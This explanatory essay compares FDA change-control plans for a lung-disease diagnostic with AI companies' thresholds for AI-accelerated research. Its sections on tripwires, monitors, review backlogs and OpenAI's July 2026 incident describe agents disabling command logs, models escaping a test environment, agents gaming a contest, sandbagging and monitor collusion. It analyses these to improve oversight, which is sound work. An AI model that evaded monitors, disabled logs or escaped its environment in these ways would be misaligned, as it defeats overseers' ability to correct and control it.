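Software can meet limits on overall performance and still perform poorly for some patients. Among patients whose lung capacity was close to normal, both versions identified only 11.8% of those with the disease. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also tested version 2 on the same 300 patients as version 1, and they acknowledge that this is not a new independent validation. If Imvaria keeps testing on those patients, its developers may gradually learn what works for that group in particular. In its guidance, the FDA suggests that makers who reuse test data explain how they will prevent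 this.

The plan limited how Imvaria could retrain the model, and the company made one change specified in advance. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues note that even measuring how much each new input contributed would have required model versions outside the plan's scope. They also cite research in which a Fibresolve model predicted how likely patients with various lung diseases were to die. Selling the software for that purpose would change its intended use, so the company would have to apply again.

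### Uptake and monitoring after approval

In 2024 the FDA authorised 168 devices that use machine learning, and 28 (16.7%) had a plan for changes approved in advance. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, took these figures from the agency's public summaries. More than half of the plans were for radiology devices. By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices in total, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*.

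Almost all the experience so far comes from updates that people make and release. In late 2024 an FDA official said the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI devices, Healthcare Dive reported. The guidance does allow a plan to cover updates that software installs automatically, even continuously. The FDA says it will consider such plans but that they are more complex, and suggests that makers set clear limits on what automatic updates may change.

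There is little evidence about what happens after approval. The FDA expects makers to track harm and performance as they change a device, and suggests they consider when to restore an earlier version. But outsiders often lack a baseline for comparison, since only 49 of the 168 summaries that Almarie and colleagues examined gave both sensitivity and specificity. Only 26 reported patients' race or ethnicity, which makes it hard to tell whether a device would work equally well in a different population. Simulations by Feng and colleagues suggest that this matters, because the policies that controlled bio-creep could stop doing so when the patients changed.

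Almarie and colleagues also cite a review of AI devices on the American market, which found that nearly a fifth of them had marketing that described abilities outside the authorised use. This shows that companies can exceed a written limit on a device's use while the device stays on sale, though it doesn't show that the software had changed.

Monitoring can also be slow. In the Fibresolve study, the median time from a patient's first assessment to a final diagnosis was 213 days. A monitor that compared the software's answers with final diagnoses would detect a bad update about seven months late. If doctors trusted the software and skipped the surgery that would have settled the diagnosis, some errors might never be discovered.

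### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

Regulators elsewhere are taking up the idea. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for adopting such plans. The European Union's AI Act contains a similar rule for *high-risk* systems, which include AI in many medical devices and AI used outside medicine for purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring.

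Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes determined in advance do not count as substantial modifications under Article 43. The provider has to describe these changes in the technical documentation and explain how the system will continue to comply.

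The two schemes differ in who checks the list of permitted changes. The FDA reviews every plan itself. Under the AI Act, an outside body helps assess medical devices that count as high-risk. For most other high-risk uses, the provider does the assessment alone, so it could in effect approve its own list.

The definition in Article 3 has applied since February 2025, but amendments agreed in 2026 postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until those dates, the rule on substantial modification has little practical effect. Even after them, it won't cover an AI company's internal research agent merely because the agent improves itself. General-purpose models come under separate duties and a code of practice.

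### Why the scheme suits Fibresolve

Fibresolve only answers yes or no, so no matter how Imvaria retrains it, a new version can't delete a file, send a message or rewrite its own test. The main danger in an update is a wrong answer, and people can measure how often that happens because they have cases with known answers. Surgical tissue supported the diagnosis for 94.7% of the 300 patients. Nobody has a comparable set of cases for everything a general agent might do. An agent could do harm that no test covered, as when the model that Betley and colleagues trained to write insecure code also began giving dangerous advice.

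People also chose Fibresolve's new inputs before they trained the model. A self-improving agent searches for changes, and much of its value comes from finding ones nobody thought of. Before running the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues could have listed "changes to the editing tool", but they could not have described the tool its agents eventually wrote.

Self-improving AI could also change much faster than the FDA reviews devices. The FDA's median review in 2024 took 162 days. In that time, a system working at the Darwin Gödel Machine's pace would produce about 970 new agents. A gate could hold back the unlisted changes for that long, but this would put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals did not have to wait. Medical regulation reduces this problem because everyone who sells a device in the United States faces the same rules.

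Finally, Fibresolve takes no part in its own approval. It can't recognise a test and behave differently, and it doesn't write the protocol or explain the results to reviewers, whereas a general agent might do all three.

The FDA is now considering devices that lie between these extremes. In August, it published a discussion paper (FDA, 2026) on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images, and said these devices may introduce risks that other AI devices don't. The paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, supports that approach and notes that some of these systems can initiate clinical orders. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments with widely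 varying advice.

### A plan for a coding agent

The scheme's treatment of unforeseen changes is the part most likely to carry over to self-improving AI. A change control plan holds back any change that isn't on its approved list, so designers only have to describe the changes they are willing to allow. With an ordinary tripwire, which allows anything that doesn't exceed a limit, they have to predict what harmful changes will look like.

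For the coding agent in the earlier example, a plan might permit changes to the editing tool and the agent's stored notes. Each new version would have to solve at least as many held-out programming tasks as the last one, and its refusal rate for harmful requests would have to stay within two points of the reference version's. An engineer would review everything else before it took effect. The one-line change that switched off the command log was well under the 500-line limit, but it would wait for review here because the plan doesn't permit changes to the log.

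A simple program outside the agent could enforce the list, since it only has to check which files a change touches. The refusal test would still be necessary because a permitted change can have unintended effects, just as the notes made Shao and colleagues' coding agent less likely to refuse harmful requests. The agent's permissions also matter, because if the editing tool can write to any file on the machine, a new version of the tool could switch off the log while running, without any change to the log's own code.

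This approach suits edits to a harness much better than updates to a model's weights. A plan could list "retrain on this month's programming tasks", but retraining can alter any of the model's behaviour, so reviewers would learn very little from the plan about what had changed and would have to rely almost entirely on the tests.

Even for a harness, the plan saves reviewers' time only if most useful improvements are of kinds that people can list in advance. Otherwise, engineers will have to review nearly every change or keep widening the list until it excludes very little. A company could check this beforehand by counting how many of its agent's past improvements a proposed list would have covered.

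## AI companies' thresholds for AI that carries out AI research

Imvaria can't change Fibresolve in ways its plan doesn't cover without going back to the FDA. An AI company needs no such approval to let its models work on their own successors. It has its own document, in which it lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous and promises to act when a model gains them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all list the ability to carry out or speed up AI research. By autumn 2026, Anthropic was close to its threshold for this ability, and possibly past it.

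### If-then commitments and limit evaluations

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls such a promise an *if-then commitment*. If a model has capability X, the company must either have safeguards Y in place or delay the model's development or release. Capability X is the *tripwire capability*. Unlike Yudkowsky's counter, a tripwire capability doesn't stop anything by itself. Someone has to test for it, conclude that the model has it, and then act.

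These commitments let a company prepare expensive safeguards without paying for them before it needs them. Karnofsky therefore reserves them for threats that could plausibly cause tens of billions of dollars in damage and that need safeguards nobody could put together quickly. If a cheap fix exists, the company should just apply it. By December 2024, the three companies had published detailed frameworks, but none had explained how it chose its thresholds. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, sketched a way to choose them.

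In that sketch, a model reaches the tripwire for AI research if it can do all the work of the main research teams at a top AI company for a similar total cost, or if it makes AI progress dramatically faster than in 2022–2024 by any mechanism. The second condition covers a model that speeds up research without resembling a human researcher. A leading company's top research teams have at most a few hundred people, and Karnofsky worries that a model that could replace them might be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands more researchers. Safeguards designed for the old pace could then quickly become out of date.

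A *limit evaluation* is the hardest test of an ability that anyone could run in practice. For biological weapons, it might measure whether a model can guide a novice through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making a weapon. For AI research, a realistic test might take months and a large computing budget. Companies therefore mostly run simpler tests that any model able to pass the limit evaluation would also pass. Failing a simpler test is good evidence that the model lacks the ability, but passing one shows very little. A model that passes the limit evaluation may still lack the ability in real conditions, but no practical test could show this. Karnofsky argues that the company should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the ability.

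According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to "saturate", so they no longer registered further gains. Once that happens, a company has to run much harder tests or measure the speed of its research directly.

### What the three companies have promised

| Company | Threshold for AI research |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
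| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Anthropic | Progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has substantially accelerated AI progress |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost |

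Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines the OpenAI levels. At the High level, the company must have strong security controls for the model. At the Critical level, it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

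OpenAI also plans for the possibility that a model will deliberately do badly in a test (*sandbagging*). Testers should then find a way to bring out the model's full ability, or work from a cautious upper estimate of it. This is a sensible response to models that recognise tests, but it only works if someone notices the sandbagging or allows for it in advance.

Google DeepMind's levels come from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Both levels call for stronger security and for a safety case, a written argument that the risks are acceptable. The company extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach the research levels. Internal use matters for self-improvement because a model can speed up research for months before any customer uses it.

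Anthropic has changed its policy twice in 2026. In February, it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic later took the position that it would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would only change who leads. The table uses the paraphrase of the July version's threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Since February, Anthropic has still had to determine whether it has crossed a threshold, but crossing one has not committed it to stop unilaterally.

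### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI gives the step from its model o1 to o3 as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of a fifth of the time a generation took in 2024, which implies that a generation then took about 20 weeks. If "several months" means six months (26 weeks), the company would complete six and a half generations before it met the condition, equal to two and a half years of progress at the 2024 pace. If it means three months, the company would still complete more than three generations first.

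This calculation also assumes that research jumps straight to five times its 2024 speed. If it accelerates gradually, months spent at four times that speed don't count towards the condition. As with the improvements counter, the limit has to leave room for whatever the system gains before the stop takes effect. Because the waiting period is part of the limit, the limit protects people only if danger begins several generations after research first reaches the fivefold speed.

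It is also hard to tell whether research has reached that speed. OpenAI does not define what makes two generations equivalent. The efficiency of pretraining algorithms is one of the better-measured trends in AI, yet Epoch AI's estimate of its doubling time ranged from 4.5 to 14.3 months. When the ordinary pace is uncertain by a factor of three, a fivefold acceleration is hard to establish within a few months. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether it had met its own threshold. Its system card for GPT-5.5 names outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement.

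The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and conclude that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk. OpenAI itself would make that judgment while under pressure from a competitor.

In the scheme's defence, the speed condition, which OpenAI calls a *lagging indicator*, isn't the only way to reach the Critical level. The *leading indicator*, a superhuman research-scientist agent, should trigger the halt before anyone has measured months of rapid progress. Requiring sustained speed also prevents false alarms, since one generation may arrive early just because two projects happened to finish together. The High level is meant to give warning well before either indicator is met. OpenAI says that by the High level it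 will need to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that the Critical level will demand.

OpenAI's design has earlier warnings as well as a late one, but the earlier ones are weak. OpenAI specifies no test for a superhuman research scientist, so reasonable people could disagree for months about whether it had one. The only safeguard specific to the High level is security, which makes the model harder to steal but doesn't slow the research or check what the next model will do. The halt at the Critical level is a real commitment, but OpenAI can end it by specifying adequate safeguards, and it hasn't yet said what those would be.

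One proposed replacement would halt development when a model's *time horizon* passes two months, as judged by an independent body. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a person, that a model completes half the time. Two months, or about 350 working hours, is roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading conference. This limit is clearer, but it would be hard to test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, near the top of what METR's tasks could measure. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, the recent rate reported by Anthropic, a model would get from 16 hours to 350 in about a year and a half. Someone would have to build much longer tests before then.

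### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's threshold requires an estimate of how fast its research is going, and METR produced one in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

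The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the score rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, meaning that Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress at its earlier rate in one year. After considering the other evidence, METR judged that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. A figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR.

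Unlike the slope trigger that Jafari and colleagues proposed, this ratio doesn't change if someone adds ten points to every score. But it assumes that a point means the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as at the bottom. If recent points were easier to gain, part of the apparent acceleration would come from the scale. Different ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this lower figure may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

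Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump at Mythos, with no change in the underlying pace, could explain the results from the public models alone. Adding models that only Anthropic's staff could use raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that explanation much less convincing. Outsiders who test only released models may therefore not notice an acceleration until well after it begins.

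METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial rise in late 2025.

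Readers can't check much of this reasoning or recalculate the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions and to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment is still much better evidence than the company's word alone, because outsiders saw the data and had no financial stake in the answer.

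### Faster researchers and faster progress

A company can double its rate of progress only by speeding up its researchers much more than that. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why. Models improve partly because of better algorithms and partly because companies train them with more computing power. If each accounts for half of progress and the growth in computing power stays the same, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

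(1 + 3) / 2 = 2

Better algorithms in turn depend on both researchers' work and experiments, which need computing power. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to

√(labour × computing power for experiments)

Tripling this speed without extra computing power takes nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that the current increase is about tenfold. Staff at Anthropic informally estimate that it is about twelvefold.

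Other estimates differ. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, calculated from the eightfold rise in merged code that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. That calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it.

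These figures could all be roughly right, because they measure different things. A rule to stop when AI doubles the speed of research may therefore have taken effect early in 2026, or may not have taken effect yet, depending on whether it refers to researchers' output or to the progress of the models. By Cotra's arithmetic, OpenAI's fivefold acceleration would require algorithms to improve nine times as fast and labour to increase 81-fold, unless computing power also grew faster. The model is rough, but it suggests how much AI labour a company could be using before speed alone put it at the Critical level.

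### Whether Anthropic crossed its threshold

The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

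METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold. It agrees with Anthropic that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe. In November, Anthropic said in the filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra, giving a personal opinion, thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold.

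The two sides are close on the numbers and disagree mostly about how to treat the uncertainty. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 leaves open whether the pace of progress has doubled. Fibresolve's plan specified in advance that uncertainty would count against the maker. Under an equally strict rule, Anthropic would have to treat the threshold as crossed until it could show that the acceleration was below two. In its public wording in August, it instead treated the threshold as not crossed until shown otherwise.

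The ratio also depends on the comparison period. METR's baseline is the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's threshold refers to the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. If progress was unusually fast for part of that period, the ratio would be lower than METR's. If AI was already helping by 2025, the pace without it would have been slower and the ratio higher.

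A doubling would fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold condition. It would be closer to Google DeepMind's acceleration level, since an earlier version of that framework gave "2x" as its example. But each framework covers only the company's own models, so a doubling at Anthropic would trigger nothing at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At Anthropic, it would lead mainly to further reporting and outside review. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already called in September for the whole industry to slow down.

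Outside review can still correct a company's reasoning. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR was measuring this acceleration by the autumn.

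### Limits on pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that companies could share. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for using *pretraining loss*, which records how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position *i*, the loss over *n* tokens is

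*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

and the perplexity is e^*L*. For example, a model that gives each correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. A model that gives each a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes Pachocki's proposal that companies adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. This is an if-then commitment, and a company can measure the loss early, during pretraining, before the training that turns a model into an assistant. Loss also continues to measure progress after models get nearly every answer on a benchmark right, when the benchmark no longer can.

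OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If OpenAI measured generations by loss alone, it would have exceeded its fivefold condition for several months.

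But OpenAI's own example shows why loss can't define a generation. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that o3 had about the same loss as the older GPT-4o but scored 149 on a general capability index, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards successful answers.

A limit on loss creates the same problem as a limit on edits to heuristics that the program no longer uses. A company at its limit would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. It could also use the wait to find better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit was lifted. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports shared measures and published the company's loss curve, but argues that a complete scheme has to make up for such drawbacks.

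Anthropic's published measures of AI-led research, oversight of agents and use of computing power could cover part of the gap. The measure of computing power should show any shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Anthropic also plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would check the figures, verify safety practices and report incidents. This would be a considerable improvement on a single eleven-week visit, particularly if the evaluators could publish the evidence behind their conclusions.

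### What European and Californian rules add

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and requires signatories to assess risks including loss of human control. They must also define measurable levels of risk and estimate when their models will reach the next level.

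Signatories must also set trigger points for lighter evaluations during a model's development, for example after a certain amount of time or training compute. Companies must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, with an initial report due within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. But the Act's duties mainly concern models that companies place on the European market, so a model used only for internal research may not be covered.

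California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they manage the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months. At the pace METR measured, three months of research would produce about as much progress as six months did at the earlier rate.

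Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The two OpenAI coding agents that weakened safeguards would count only if their actions involved such deception and materially raised that risk.

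The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later stages of training. Like a cap on an agent's processor-hours, this threshold becomes looser as algorithms improve, because a company can then train an equally capable model with fewer operations.

SB 53 also makes a company's promises partly enforceable, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes and can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. But the law does not prescribe a threshold for research speed, and it lets companies revise their own. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, whereas a maker that wants to change its plan under the FDA's scheme generally needs a new review first.

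## What happens after a limit is exceeded

Exceeding a threshold in a company's framework, like triggering a tripwire on a coding agent, only starts a process. In the 500-line rule example, one engineer handled that process alone. When a larger system exceeds a limit, people have to stop the system, preserve the evidence, find the cause, decide what to do, and then restart the system or reverse its changes. These steps are harder when the reviewers didn't write the code.

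### From the stop to the restart

An agent that exceeds a limit after weeks of work may have started other programs, rented machines or passed its changes on to other agents. The stop has to reach all of these, which is harder than suspending one program. In a system that keeps an archive of versions, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, a faulty agent's descendants may have the same fault, so reviewers need a record of every version's parent. They also need to know in advance which tasks should finish before a stop, since halting an agent halfway through moving a database can itself cause damage.

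Restoring an earlier version straight away, the most obvious repair, can destroy evidence because the old files may overwrite the faulty program and its notes. An engineer should first copy these, together with the exact model, settings and inputs, or nobody will be able to rerun what happened. The record of the agent's actions should also come from outside the agent, because an agent that keeps its own logs could have changed them.

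To find the cause, engineers would normally ask the code's author what it was for. If an agent wrote the code, they can ask the agent, but its answer may be plausible but wrong. They can also search the program's history without understanding the code. Suppose an agent has made 1,000 modifications since the program last behaved well. The engineers test the version after the 500th. If it misbehaves, the fault entered in the first 500 modifications; otherwise, it entered later. Each test halves the number of modifications that could be responsible, so ten tests are enough to narrow the search to one.

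The search is slower when the fault appears only some of the time. If a faulty version misbehaves in 10% of runs, reviewers need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault, so ten tests could take nearly 300 runs. Several modifications may also cause a fault together, as OpenAI believes happened with the sycophantic GPT-4o. The search would then find only the modification that completed the combination.

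After a system is stopped for exceeding a limit, someone has to decide whether it can run again. They need a standard that people wrote before the limit was exceeded. Otherwise, they may let the system run just to avoid further delay.

Reversing a modification restores the program but doesn't recall emails it has sent or delete copies it has made elsewhere. The modification may also return. In the experiment by Roesner and Kohno, contaminated practice tasks led a meta agent to add an instruction to skip a security check. If someone had deleted the instruction but left the tasks in place, the meta agent might well have added it again. Reviewers therefore also have to fix whatever made the harmful change look like an improvement.

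### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 modifications, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It misses one harmful modification and raises 9 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real.

In the earlier example, about 14% of the alarms were real even though the monitor was less accurate, because about one change in 100 was harmful, compared with one in 1,000 here. If *p* is the share of modifications that are harmful, *s* the share of those that the monitor catches and *f* the share of harmless ones that it flags, then

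share of alarms that are real = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If the monitor caught every harmful modification, the share of alarms that are real would rise only from 8% to 9%. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag at most 0.09% of harmless modifications, about one eleventh of its present rate.

### When reviewers can't keep up

If 200 flagged changes arrive every day and the reviewers can clear 50, the backlog grows by 150 a day. After 30 days, 4,500 changes are waiting, and if the reviewers take them in order, a change flagged that day will wait 90 days.

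The monitor above would raise 200 alarms a day at about 18,400 modifications a day, a volume a large company could plausibly reach. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026), an analyst's column, reports that Anthropic had some 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at once on its most-used internal platform in August. If each agent proposed one change a day, the monitor would raise about 330 alarms a day.

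The damage from a review backlog depends on whether flagged changes must wait for review before taking effect. Making them wait keeps the harmful ones out, but also delays about 138 harmless changes a day. If flagged changes instead stay in effect until someone reviews them, about 12 harmful ones enter the running system each day.

The easiest remedy is to raise the limit so that the monitor flags fewer modifications. Suppose the monitor gives each modification a risk score, and the scores of harmless and harmful modifications follow bell curves of equal width. To reduce the alarms from 200 a day to 50, the company has to raise the limit until the monitor flags only about 77% of harmful modifications. Reviewers then reach 14 of the roughly 18 harmful modifications the agents make each day, up from four when they were overloaded. However, four harmful modifications a day raise no alarm, compared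 with two before.

The reviewers could also keep the old limit and read the 50 highest-scoring changes each day. They would find the same 14. A gate could hold the rest, but some changes would then wait forever.

A better limit would avoid false alarms while still catching real problems. For example, the 500-line rule could ignore renamed variables. But someone would first have to study the false alarms to find what they have in common, and a loosely written exception could let harmful changes through. If the rule ignored any edit that was mostly renaming, an agent could switch off its log in such an edit without triggering a review.

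Slowing the system to a quarter of its pace would also cut the alarms to 50 a day, and the monitor would still catch the same share of harmful changes. But the company would lose three quarters of its improvements while the slowdown lasted.

The other remedy is to have AI systems do most of the reviewing. Suppose a second monitor checks each alarm, is as accurate as the first and makes independent errors. Of the 9 real alarms and 100 false ones, it would pass on about 8 real ones and 1 false one. People would read about 17 alarms a day instead of 200, and nearly 90% would be real. But the share of harmful modifications that go undetected would rise from 1 in 10 to about 2 in 10.

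The assumption that the two monitors' errors are independent is doubtful. Ginns and colleagues argue that only a monitor with abilities similar to the research model's could check everything, but warn that one from the same provider might share the model's blind spots or be drawn into colluding with it. A second monitor that made exactly the same mistakes as the first would remove none of the false alarms, and one that colluded with the research model could dismiss the alarms that mattered most. Ginns and colleagues would therefore add a monitor from a different AI company, though a developer may not want a competitor's model to read its research.

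AI review also takes computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system with several stages. Detectors that need little computing power check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that need more. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

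### Alarms that come too late

People can also respond too slowly when there are only a few alarms. Frontier describes a simulated mathematics conference that Google DeepMind held for a hundred AI agents. One agent found a way to get credit for worthless proofs, and others copied it. Some agents reported the cheating, and one sent the organisers a technical report with a proposed fix. The contest collapsed about half an hour after the first agent discovered the trick, and the human organisers read the complaints only afterwards.

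The agents' reports were accurate and went to the right people, but no rule required the contest to stop in response. The organisers could accept this because the experiment ran in an isolated system. A rule that paused the contest at the first complaint might have saved it, but a losing agent could then have stopped the contest with a false complaint.

Under its monitoring rules, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing when in doubt is a sensible default when a mistaken pause does much less harm than a missed breach. But if the alert and the teams' check each take the full 30 minutes, the activity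 continues for an hour.

### OpenAI's summer of 2026

In July 2026, two of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and gained access to another company's systems. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, quotes outside experts who thought the models had reached the Critical level for cyber capability, at which OpenAI's framework requires a halt to further development. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project, conceded that the wording left room for dispute. OpenAI did not say whether it agreed with the experts. It said its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing a review of the incident with external advisers.

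OpenAI then judged separately that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an upcoming model that it said had taken no part in the incident. It announced this on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It published its policy on pacing development on 18 August and *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September.

| Work affected | What OpenAI did | How long it lasted |
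|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Paused them immediately after the July incident | Restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then cleared each workload separately |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Paused it | Two weeks |
| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Held it back | Until 28 August |
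| Internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements | Paused it from 7 August | Much of it was still on hold on 18 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Held them back | Still on hold on 1 September |

OpenAI's announcements do not name the people who made these decisions. The 7 August post says only that "we" had reached the conclusion about Astra the night before, from internal evaluations and expert assessments. Under the framework, an internal group advises, OpenAI's leadership decides and a board committee oversees. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said the company had informed the government voluntarily. The announcements mention no outside body whose approval OpenAI needed before resuming.

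OpenAI took precautions before it was sure that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. It announced on 1 September that Astra had crossed it, so waiting for that conclusion would have delayed the new restrictions by more than three weeks. Anthropic had taken the opposite approach to its own threshold for research speed.

One of the two kinds of evidence for resuming was that OpenAI had changed the conditions under which its models trained. It isolated risky work more strictly, restricted internet access, extended its monitoring and strengthened its alignment training. It says it restarted the large run once the new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI wrote those requirements and also judged whether it had met them.

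Second, OpenAI tested Astra's behaviour. One set of tests used the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the July incident and gave the model a chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. The older GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of these tests, and Astra in none. In another test, an automatic reviewer refused to allow an action, and Astra never tried to get around the refusal.

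The difference between 56% and zero is large, and the test addresses the failure that had just occurred. But zero attempts in 100 tests, for example, would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. Astra might also have recognised the test. The large run was meant to produce future versions of Astra, so good behaviour in the present version is weaker evidence of how those versions would behave. OpenAI partly allowed for this by doing smaller training runs first and extending its monitoring to training itself.

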